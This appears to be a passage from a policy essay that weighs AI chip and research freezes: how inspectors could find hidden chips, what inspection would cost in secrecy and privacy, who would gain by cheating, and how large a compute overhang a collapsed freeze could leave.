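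In its draft treaty, MIRI accepts that inspectors cannot find every chip and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about 18 days. The draft requires approval for training runs larger than this, but inspectors would have no direct way to detect one on such a cluster. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins, would take about five years.

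A group could try to go faster by linking many small clusters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run of this kind was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. But 0.1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²³ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft requires approval.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban, especially once AI systems can do the research. Until then, most projects need both chips and experts, so inspectors can find a project by looking for either. After that, a project might need only chips.

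### Could inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips?

Plan A estimates that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most of the chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that about 99% of chips are in large data centres that governments could declare.

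The 98.5% figure seems fairly cautious compared with the authors' more detailed estimate, which a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes. That estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The authors say that they remain quite uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects.

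A small share of the world's chips can still provide a lot of computing power. The commenter's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. The danger would therefore grow with the world's stock of chips, even if inspectors always found 98.5% of them.

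Running that many chips in secret would be harder than obtaining them. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 1.5 million would draw about a gigawatt, and a government would have to disguise a huge data centre or spread the chips over many sites. The median does not account for the chance that someone would find them.

Smuggling gives a rough check on how well customer records work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Nvidia's records probably list the wrong final owner for many of these chips. Some may be in large data centres that a satellite could easily find, and the estimate covers a period without mutual inspections. Still, the width of the range suggests that outsiders can't count China's chips to within a million H100-equivalents.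 A 98.5% success rate would probably require far more access than outsiders have now.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes how manufacturers could modify new chips to help governments monitor their use. This would do little to reveal chips already hidden. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update a chip's firmware, its built-in software, so inspectors need to find the chip first.

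### What inspection would cost

Rodriguez and Cox cite Kokotajlo's estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The loss of secrets and privacy would be a much more serious problem than the expense.

An inspector who can check every mask in a fab can also learn how the fab works. Chinese inspectors at TSMC might see manufacturing methods that the United States has spent years trying to keep from China. Verifying a shutdown would reveal far less, because inspectors could do it mostly from outside. Scher and colleagues accept that their broader agreement could leak sensitive information.

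Inspectors at AI companies could make the agreement less stable. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Automated code review would reduce this risk if inspectors saw only the result, but they would probably want to examine the code whenever the review flagged a violation.

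A research ban would also intrude on many people's privacy. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where phones aren't allowed, and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Another measure would scan what people type into AI models, but he thinks it would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. He warns that governments without adequate safeguards could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

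Barnett and colleagues give the same high readiness grade to tracking key researchers, possibly including their location, as to confirming that a fab is shut. The grades reflect only whether the technology exists, so a measure can rank as ready even if it would seriously threaten civil liberties.

Scher and colleagues respond that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. They also argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people might control the result. These are reasonable grounds for preferring their agreement to doing nothing, but weaker grounds for preferring it to a complete halt to chip production, which would require much less surveillance of individuals but would do more economic damage and would not stop algorithms from improving.

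The table compares how well inspectors could check each measure. The last column gives rough judgements, since nobody has tested these inspections.

| Measure | What inspectors could observe | Smallest violation likely to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Production moratorium that closes whole fabs | Construction, electricity and water use, deliveries, staffing, machine shipments | A small production line with second-hand or Chinese DUV machines |
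| Production moratorium that spares consumer chips | Masks, design software, high-bandwidth memory, finished chips | A few wafers if inspectors check every mask; thousands of chips a year if they only sample wafers |
| Performance cap | Masks, and chips bought and taken apart | A batch that a government keeps for itself |
| Node freeze | Shipments and servicing of lithography machines, density of finished chips | A research programme inside a working fab |
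| Monitoring of existing chips | Large data centres, electricity use, sales records | Clusters of a few chips anywhere; possibly a million or more H100-equivalents held by a major power |
| Research freeze at known companies | Code, training runs, research plans, interviews | An idea that an engineer remembers and tests elsewhere |
| Research freeze on secret or small groups | Whistleblowers, intelligence, chip purchases | A few people with about 8 H100s |
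| Ban on publication | Papers, public code, conferences | Private sharing among a few researchers |

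## Who would gain by breaking a freeze

A freeze can hold even if inspectors miss some violations, as long as those tempted to cheat expect to end up worse off. Their expectation depends on the chance of detection, the size of the gain, the punishment, and how much they value the agreement.

### When cheating pays

A party has good reason to comply when

G × (1 − p) < p × P + V

G is what the party gains if nobody notices in time to respond, and p is the chance that somebody does. P is the penalty in that case, such as a fine, prison or another state's retaliation. V is how much of the agreement's value the party can expect to lose by cheating. If the agreement is worth $100 million to a company and cheating has a 30% chance of ending it, V is $30 million.

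A single company or research team could hardly end a treaty by itself, so its V is close to zero. It then has reason to comply if p is greater than G ÷ (G + P).

A large fab that legally makes phone chips could slip in one illegal wafer per thousand, enough for about 17,000 AI chips a year. At $26,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, they would sell for $442 million. This ignores production costs, so it slightly overstates the gain from cheating. If the owner would lose a $20 billion fab when caught, a detection chance of about 2% is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors could get that chance by checking 22 randomly chosen wafers a year, instead of the 3,000 needed for near-certainty.

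The table compares this fab with one that the treaty has already closed. The closed fab's owner risks only a $1 billion fine for secretly making the same number of chips.

| | Detection needed at $26,000 a chip | Detection needed at five times that price |
|---|---|---|
| Fab with a legal business to lose | 2% | 10% |
| Closed fab | 31% | 69% |

Letting fabs make phone chips makes violations harder to detect but gives the owners a strong reason not to commit them. This doesn't deter cheating when a government orders its own fab to cheat, because that government would not punish the fab.

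A small research team is much harder to deter. Suppose five people with 8 H100s find a training method that a company would buy for $20 million. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance p that at least one of them does is about 2.5%. To deter them, the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $790 million, or nearly $160 million per person, and few prison sentences would feel that bad.

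Governments could reduce the gain instead. If inspectors reviewed training on all large clusters, no company could safely use the method, and it might be worth only $200,000 to the team in pay and prestige. A penalty equivalent to $1.6 million per person would then be enough. Governments could also pay informers more than the $4 million each member would get from the sale. If that raised each person's chance of reporting to 10% a year, p would rise to 41%, and the penalty needed would fall to about $6 million per person.

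### The leading state

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). While it lasted, a production moratorium would preserve America's five-to-one advantage over China.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement, which caps training, would give up America's technological lead, since nobody could use extra chips to train a better model. If governments combined the cap with a moratorium, the United States would lose its lead in models but keep the chips needed to regain that lead. Keeping the chips would make the agreement more valuable to the United States, but it would also increase what the country could gain by breaking the agreement.

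Plan A would shrink the American lead in compute. In its scenario, the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The post raises the concern that China would then be much more likely to win if the deal collapsed and a race began. An American government that shared this concern should prefer a moratorium to Plan A.

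### The second state

A moratorium would keep China behind, but China might still sign if it expected to fall further behind without one. If the American stock of chips grew tenfold every two years and China's grew fivefold, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would rise from 5:1 to 10:1 after two years and 20:1 after four. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. A moratorium would give China less than a tie because it would preserve the American lead. China would also lose less than the United States from a halt in production, because it already struggles to get good chips. IFP quotes the head of DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem is the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money.

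A freeze becomes less attractive to China as its own chip industry improves. Once Chinese firms can make EUV machines in quantity, a freeze would stop the country just as it was catching up. China's interest in a freeze also depends on how it plans to use AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances by one country quickly reach the other, and that China is most likely to lead in applications. A country focused on applications could accept a node freeze fairly easily, but a moratorium would deprive it of the chips needed to run AI throughout its economy.

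China could also sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its scenario less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing even if its secret project failed. The objection is good, because a cheater keeps the benefits of the agreement until somebody catches it. Even a 10% chance of success is worth taking if the loss from failure is less than a ninth of the gain from success.

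Much therefore depends on whether the other side would punish a violation. Under Plan A, each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Forethought doubts that governments would choose destruction, because the economic damage would be certain and immediate. Under a hardware freeze, the other country could respond by restarting its own training and chip production. This would be much less damaging, but it would also restart the race both countries wanted to avoid.

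In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a post on his personal blog, Friedman argues that both countries could fear AI and still have no bargain that each would want to keep. He reports the planners' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A government that believes this will value the agreement at perhaps half what it would be worth if it were sure to last. That lowers V, so expecting collapse makes cheating more attractive.

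### Countries with fabs or toolmakers

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would lose sales under a freeze without gaining any lead in AI. They probably wouldn't cheat to build superintelligence themselves, but they would be more tempted to overlook a company that sold machines, spare parts or chips to a state that wanted to build it. A government that couldn't buy an EUV machine legally might pay several times the usual €240 million for one.

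Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if that failed. Yearly compensation that stops when inspectors find a violation gives a country a reason to keep complying, whereas a single payment at the start does not, because the country keeps it either way.

Other countries have more to gain the longer the leading countries pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years. A third country that would never win a race against the two of them might win if both had paused.

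### Firms, researchers and the price of chips

Large companies have a lot to lose by cheating, but they can often get what they want legally. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. A freeze that depends on many governments would have to withstand similar lobbying for years.

Smugglers have less to lose. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives cites journalists who interviewed participants in eight networks smuggling H100 chips into China. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers.

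Scarcity makes chip smuggling more profitable. At $26,000 a chip, a smuggler has to sell about 3,800 H100s to take in $100 million. If a moratorium raised the price fivefold, about 770 would be enough, and a smaller shipment is easier to hide. Successful enforcement also raises the price that the remaining smugglers can charge. To deter smuggling as well as before, governments would have to raise penalties as fast as prices or catch a larger share of violators.

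Even legal sales suggest that buyers will pay a high price for less powerful chips when they can't get better ones. According to IFP, three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for over $16 billion, or about $12,000 each. That is nearly half the price of an H100 for less than a sixth of the processing power, though part of the price surely reflects the H20's fast memory.

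A moratorium without a research freeze encourages smugglers the most. If algorithms improve 3x a year, each illegal chip can do three times as much useful work as it could the year before, so buyers will probably pay more for it. A node freeze encourages smugglers much less, because chips remain on sale and their price only stops falling.

Companies that already own chips would profit from the scarcity a moratorium creates, so they would want governments to enforce it and would have good reason to report smugglers.

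Money is a poor guide to what individual researchers would do. A ban on publication would take away most of the prestige of a discovery, but not the satisfaction of making it. A researcher who believes that advanced AI would cure diseases may see the agreement as harmful. For that person V is negative, and the threat of prison is the only deterrent.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Incentives can also change while an agreement is in force. The economist Li Gan models this in the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration.

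A leader and a follower both pause their work on more capable AI. The follower is six months behind, and if it cheats, its progress comes from two sources:

follower's speed = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap per month

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. It accounts for 81% of the follower's speed at first but shrinks as the follower catches up and has less left to copy. Closing a six-month gap therefore takes 12 months. This is the response window, in which the leader has to discover the violation and restart its own programme.

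During the pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and needs less time to catch up.

Gan assigns payoffs of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to an open race. A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the leader catches it in time, because the race then resumes. The compliance inequality includes no penalty beyond the loss of the agreement. To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must be at least about 32%, where the expected gain (0.7 × 68%) roughly equals the expected loss (1.5 × 32%).

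A shorter window requires faster detection to reach the same 32%. If inspectors would discover an ongoing violation *m* times a month on average, their chance of finding it within *w* months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

Monitoring takes 27 × *m* from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. The table shows what happens during a planned 36-month pause.

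| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. If the leader needs two months to restart after finding a violation, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

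These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI, and small changes to the assumptions can move the dates a lot. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin at the original monitoring cost. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first in the example.

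The danger of a race also affects whether a threat to retaliate is credible. In the scenario behind the model, an open race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would therefore rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat would not deter anyone. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. This supports Forethought's doubt that governments would carry out a punishment that also hurts them.

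A deterrent that barely works is also poor protection against a government that misjudges its interests. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the model.

### What changes if compute stops growing

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the cheater's compute keeps growing. If governments stopped that growth, a pause could last much longer at the same monitoring cost. This is the strongest argument for adding a hardware freeze to a pause, but it is an inference, because Gan's main text does not cover the case of zero growth. The table applies the paper's equations and constants to that case.

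| When compute stops growing | Response window from then on | Window at that date if compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | about 15 months | 12.0 months |
| Month 12 | about 10 months | 8.6 months |
| Month 24 | about 6.6 months | 5.7 months |

A freeze stops the window from shrinking further but doesn't restore time already lost. By the same calculation, governments would have to stop growth before about month 23 to keep the window above the 6.89 months needed.

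Only a production moratorium would bring compute growth close to zero. A freeze that halted all gains in price-performance but let companies keep buying chips would slow compute growth from the 4x a year that Gan assumes to about 2.7x. Cooperation would then last until about month 28 instead of month 18.9.

Covert production would undo part of the benefit. A country that secretly quadrupled its computing power would double its research speed and cut the 15-month window to about 10 months. The other country would still believe it had 15 months and might plan its inspections accordingly.

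Algorithmic progress would have a similar effect even without new chips. Suppose algorithms kept improving 3x a year and each improvement helped the cheater as much as an equal increase in compute. Even with a complete moratorium, the window would shrink to about 7 months by month 24, and cooperation would fail around month 25. Research would probably slow without new chips, but the moratorium would bring its full benefit only if research were frozen too.

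Keeping existing algorithms secret would help too. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower adds 2.9 months to its initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. But secrecy would not stop the catch-up time from shrinking later, because the follower's own research would still speed up as it added chips.

The argument for a moratorium also depends on a cheater being able to use the new chips. If inspectors could keep every new chip in a monitored data centre, a secret project would have only the chips it had already hidden, however much the legal supply grew. Plan A relies on this, though one of the planners concedes in *Additional research for Plan A* that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. If 1.5% of the world's chips were hidden and the legal stock then grew a hundredfold, the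 hidden share would fall to about 0.015%, whereas under a moratorium it would stay at 1.5%.

A moratorium is most useful against a government that might seize its own monitored data centres and use all their chips. It could even help a cheater with a small hidden cluster, because the law-abiding countries would have less compute to stay ahead.

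## What happens when a freeze ends

Any freeze may end, by plan or because a party withdraws. AI developers could then use the chips, designs or ideas that had accumulated unused during the freeze. Such a stock is called an overhang, and it allows a sudden jump in capability. Its size depends mostly on which restriction was in place.

### Three stocks that could be released at once

Chips that accumulate during a freeze can be used for training as soon as the rules allow it, even if data centres have been using them to serve customers. Chip designs and manufacturing processes that nobody has been allowed to use are a slower kind of overhang, because a fab must first make the chips. Ideas for better algorithms can also accumulate, whether unpublished or public but never tested at scale, and developers can use them in their next training run once chips are available.

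Training data can also accumulate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers. It warns that the companies might generate data for later training, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

| Measure | Chips | Unbuilt designs | Unused ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
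| Training ban alone | Grow as before | Few | Methods nobody may try in a large run |
| Node freeze | Grow somewhat more slowly | New lithography machines and processes | Few |
| Performance cap | Grow somewhat more slowly | Stronger chips | Few |
| Production moratorium | No growth | New AI chips | Methods that researchers lack the chips to test |
| Research freeze | Grow as before | Few, if it covers chip design | Only secret or private work |
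| Ban on publication | Grow as before | Few | Kept by whoever found them |

Algorithmic progress depends partly on how many chips are available. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would improve only about 6x during a five-year production moratorium, instead of 243x at the usual rate. The model excludes a runaway loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If such a loop is possible, a moratorium could end with a far larger algorithmic gain ready to use.

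Untested ideas are also worth less than tested ones, since many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. After the freeze, developers would have to find out which ideas work at scale, though that might not take long if they had a lot of spare chips.

### A five-year example

Suppose the world's AI compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes in the model of a pause between two countries, and no chips wear out. If governments ban large training runs but let chip production continue, after five years the world will have 4⁵, or about 1,000, times as much AI compute as it had at the start.

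If output is instead held at its starting rate, the stock grows to about 8 times its initial size in five years. A stock that quadruples every year grows at any moment at a yearly rate of ln 4, or about 1.39, times its current size, so five years of output at the starting rate adds 6.9 times the initial stock. If the quota were the previous year's total output, which is three-quarters of the initial stock, the total would be a little under 5 times the initial stock. A production moratorium leaves the initial stock unchanged.

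Chip output can keep growing under a node freeze, because companies can build more fabs at the old node and buy more machines for them. Even if all gains in price-performance stopped, growth in spending would multiply compute by about 2.7 a year, or about 140 times in five years. A node freeze would stop only some of those gains, so the five-year increase would be somewhere between 140 and 1,000 times.

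Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to translate these stocks into speed. This companion paper models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project. As in Gan's other model, research speed grows with the square root of compute. If a freeze starts at the beginning of this period and ends with *M* times as much compute, the remaining time *T* in months follows from

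(2^(T/12) − 1) × √M = 2^(18/12) − 1

| During a five-year freeze | Compute at the end | Research speed at the restart | Time to top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only training stops | about 1,000x | 32x | about 1 month |
| Price-performance also stops improving | about 140x | 12x | 2.5 months |
| Chip output stays at its starting rate | about 8x | 2.8x | 9 months |
| Chip output stops | 1x | 1x | 18 months |

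The one-month figure is probably too low, since a large training run alone can take longer than that, and the square-root rule may not hold across a thousandfold increase. The table also omits new ideas, which would shorten all four times. Still, a ban on training and a ban on making chips would clearly leave the world in very different positions.

The AI Futures Project worries about this too. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said that if a deal broke down, countries might race with one or two orders of magnitude more compute than they would otherwise have had. If compute quadruples every year during a pause, it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in a little over three years.

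### How fast chipmaking could recover

After a production moratorium, compute could not increase sharply until fabs had made more chips. How long that took would depend on how much manufacturing capacity remained.

If fabs had kept making phone chips during the freeze, their machines, staff and suppliers would still be at work. The fabs would need masks for the AI chips, and each wafer would then take a few months to process. The makers of high-bandwidth memory might take longer to recover, because they would have lost their main customers.

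A sealed fab would be harder to restart. Its machines would drift out of adjustment, since they seem to need constant care, judging by IO+'s estimate for Chinese fabs without ASML's maintenance. The fab's engineers might have found other jobs, and new staff would have to learn through practice some of the skill of running a process at a high yield. If the fabs no longer existed, building and equipping new ones would take several years, and Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the whole supply chain.

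Suppliers could delay everyone else. If Zeiss disbanded the teams that make mirrors for EUV machines, ASML could not ship new machines however quickly its own factory reopened. Governments could pay such firms to keep their teams together. That would help the economy recover after a planned end to the freeze, but it would also let everyone get new chips sooner if the agreement collapsed. A government that mainly fears a collapse might prefer to let the teams' skills fade.

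Even an immediate restart of chip production would cause a much smaller jump than lifting a training ban would. At the initial rate of output, the stock of chips would take about nine months to double. Growth could be faster if designers had kept working on paper during the freeze. If they had kept up the usual 49% yearly gain in price-performance, the same spending would buy about 7 times as much compute after five years, and the first year of production would raise the stock of compute to about 11 times its old level. This is an upper limit, because some of the usual gain comes from experience with earlier chips, and an untested design may not work the first time.

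If a freeze on both chips and research collapsed, secret algorithmic work would produce results before new chips did, because algorithms don't have to be manufactured. An engineer who already had a tested algorithm could use it in a training run the same week and have a finished model within months.

### How the nuclear test moratorium ended

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows how much preparation matters. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out dozens more tests over the next two months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever.

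Nobody can organise a series like that in a few days, so the Soviet Union must have prepared it while the moratorium was still in force. The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September, but its big series of atmospheric tests didn't begin until April 1962. Both countries had kept their weapons laboratories and knew how to test, so they differed mainly in how much they had prepared.

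A country that expected a chip moratorium to end could prepare in the same way. It could finish designs, order masks and stockpile parts, and much of this might be legal. Inspectors could watch for some of it, and a treaty could ban masks for AI chips as well as the chips themselves. Otherwise, a country that planned to leave would have a head start over one that expected the agreement to last.

The nuclear test moratorium that ended in 1961 is an imperfect comparison for a chip moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union could already build bombs, and a nuclear test needs far less industry than a chip fab does. A government could prepare thoroughly for the end of a chip moratorium and still wait months for its first wafers. The test moratorium more closely resembles a ban on AI training, where everyone keeps their chips and can start again at once.

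### Is a sudden jump worse than steady progress?

Critics of pauses think a sudden jump in capabilities would be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced. Researchers would have little time to notice that a new model was misaligned before they built the next one. Governments and companies would also have missed the chance to adapt to a series of slightly stronger systems. In the worst case, a pause would last until ordinary computers could run dangerous models, and nobody could then control them. Gan notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

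The AI Futures Project, which wants a long pause, shares the worry. It calls the spare compute "dry tinder" and warns of a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves. It is less concerned about a pause by the United States alone, which could last only about a year before China caught up. If compute quadruples every year, it could grow at most fourfold during such a pause.

Defenders of a pause reply that these failures come from a badly designed one. They say a good pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, let people keep using and learning from existing models, and last until governments agreed that lifting it was safe. This is a good answer to the critics if the freeze ends as planned, but a much weaker one if a party walks out, because nobody would then be checking whether it was safe. It is also an argument for adding a hardware freeze to a training ban,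 with all the drawbacks that brings.

How much an overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought points out that if rapid AI progress already had a 99% chance of causing extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway progress without a pause, a collapsed deal could cause it. People who are less worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear an overhang.

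### When catching up quickly might be safer

Gan's companion paper gives a reason to doubt the critics. It divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain capability in the world, so it grows each month the model remains. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capability advances.

A developer that resumes with more compute passes through each dangerous level more quickly, so it spends less time exposed to state hazard. Step hazard stays the same because the developer takes the same steps. In Gan's main scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The model that exists at the start isn't very dangerous, so a year of waiting adds little risk, and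 the faster progress afterwards removes much more. If the pause starts after about month 12.8, the waiting adds more risk than the faster progress removes.

The result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If a developer moves twice as fast, step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total doesn't change. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more steeply than speed, and that this is what people who worry about overhangs have in mind. This could easily happen, because a team with only a day between models probably can't investigate a strange result the way a team with a month can.

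The table extends the paper's equations to a five-year freeze and to hazards that rise more steeply with speed. Step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to some power, and safety research again has no effect. The risk without a freeze is 75% in every row.

| Step hazard per month rises with | Only training stops | Chip output stays at its starting rate | Chip output stops |
|---|---|---|---|
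| speed | 59% | 71% | 78% |
| speed^1.2 | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| speed^1.5 | 94% | 77% | 78% |

If hazard is proportional to speed (an exponent of 1), the largest overhang is the safest. If hazard rises with speed to the power of 1.2, the overhang has almost no effect, and at 1.5 it is disastrous. Nobody has measured the exponent, so the paper can't settle the dispute. But it shows that an overhang isn't always dangerous, and that critics have to argue for a particular relation between speed and danger. With a production moratorium, the exponent makes no difference, because development resumes at its old pace. The risk is slightly higher than without a freeze only because five more years with the existing model add some danger.

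All of these figures assume that the time is wasted, but the main purpose of a freeze is to use it. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Five years at that rate would cut it to less than 1%, which would outweigh even the worst overhang in the table. However, the rate comes from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much regulation could reduce the risk. Researchers might also learn little about much stronger models by studying today's.

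That last possibility is a reason to pause later. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. In that case, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and governments might easily miss the right month.

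### Ending a freeze gradually

Governments could prevent most of the jump by limiting how much of the accumulated compute developers may use for research. In a policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay", a lab first devotes all its compute to safety research and then follows the path it would originally have taken, only later. Because it has more chips by then, it needs a smaller share of them:

research share = original share ÷ growth in compute during the pause

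If research originally took 50% of a lab's compute and that compute quadrupled every year, the same research would take 12.5% after a one-year pause and about 0.05% after five years. The lab could use the rest for safety research or for customers.

The strictest one-year version gives all the spare compute to safety research. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which no company would accept willingly. A less strict version spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives 21% of compute to capabilities research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. It also leaves an 8% risk if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years of service.

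Both versions need someone to check how labs use their compute. The AI Futures Project expects that regulators will find it very hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. It suggests making companies publish the work they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost, while its competitors would also benefit. The share of compute required for safety could start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the arrangement was working.

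The same proposal sets out a sequence that could serve as an exit from a pause:

- Companies first stop improving their best models, which is simple to enforce.
- Next, they may resume with perhaps 5% of their compute, while at least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research. Alternatively, they may use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- Eventually, independent assessors estimate the danger at each company, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

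Limiting research to a fixed percentage of compute is a weak limit while chips keep accumulating. Cutting the research share from 50% to 5% reduces research compute tenfold, but if total compute quadruples every year, growth makes up for this in about 20 months. If a long training ban left a thousandfold compute overhang, even 5% would be about a hundred times as much research compute as before the ban. An absolute limit, raised a little each year, would avoid this. The AI Futures Project also objects that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when governments need the time least. It prefers limits based on risk, but admits that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe.

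These designs work only if somebody is still enforcing the rules. If the deal collapses suddenly, Plan A relies on destroying the data centres built since the deal, to return both countries to where they started. This would remove the new chips, but not five years of published research. Plan A also uses tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. If the stock of chips grew no faster than that, it would be 32 times as large after five years instead of 1,000 times, and the last stretch to top-expert AI would take about five months instead of one.

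Someone also has to decide when to move from one stage to the next. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment, but a critic objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. Without them, a country that thought the pause had gone on too long could only keep waiting or break the deal.

A production moratorium would be easier to end in stages than a training ban. Governments could set a small quota for new chips and raise it each year, and inspectors could enforce it at a few fabs. To end a training ban in stages, governments would have to stop thousands of owners from using chips that were already running.
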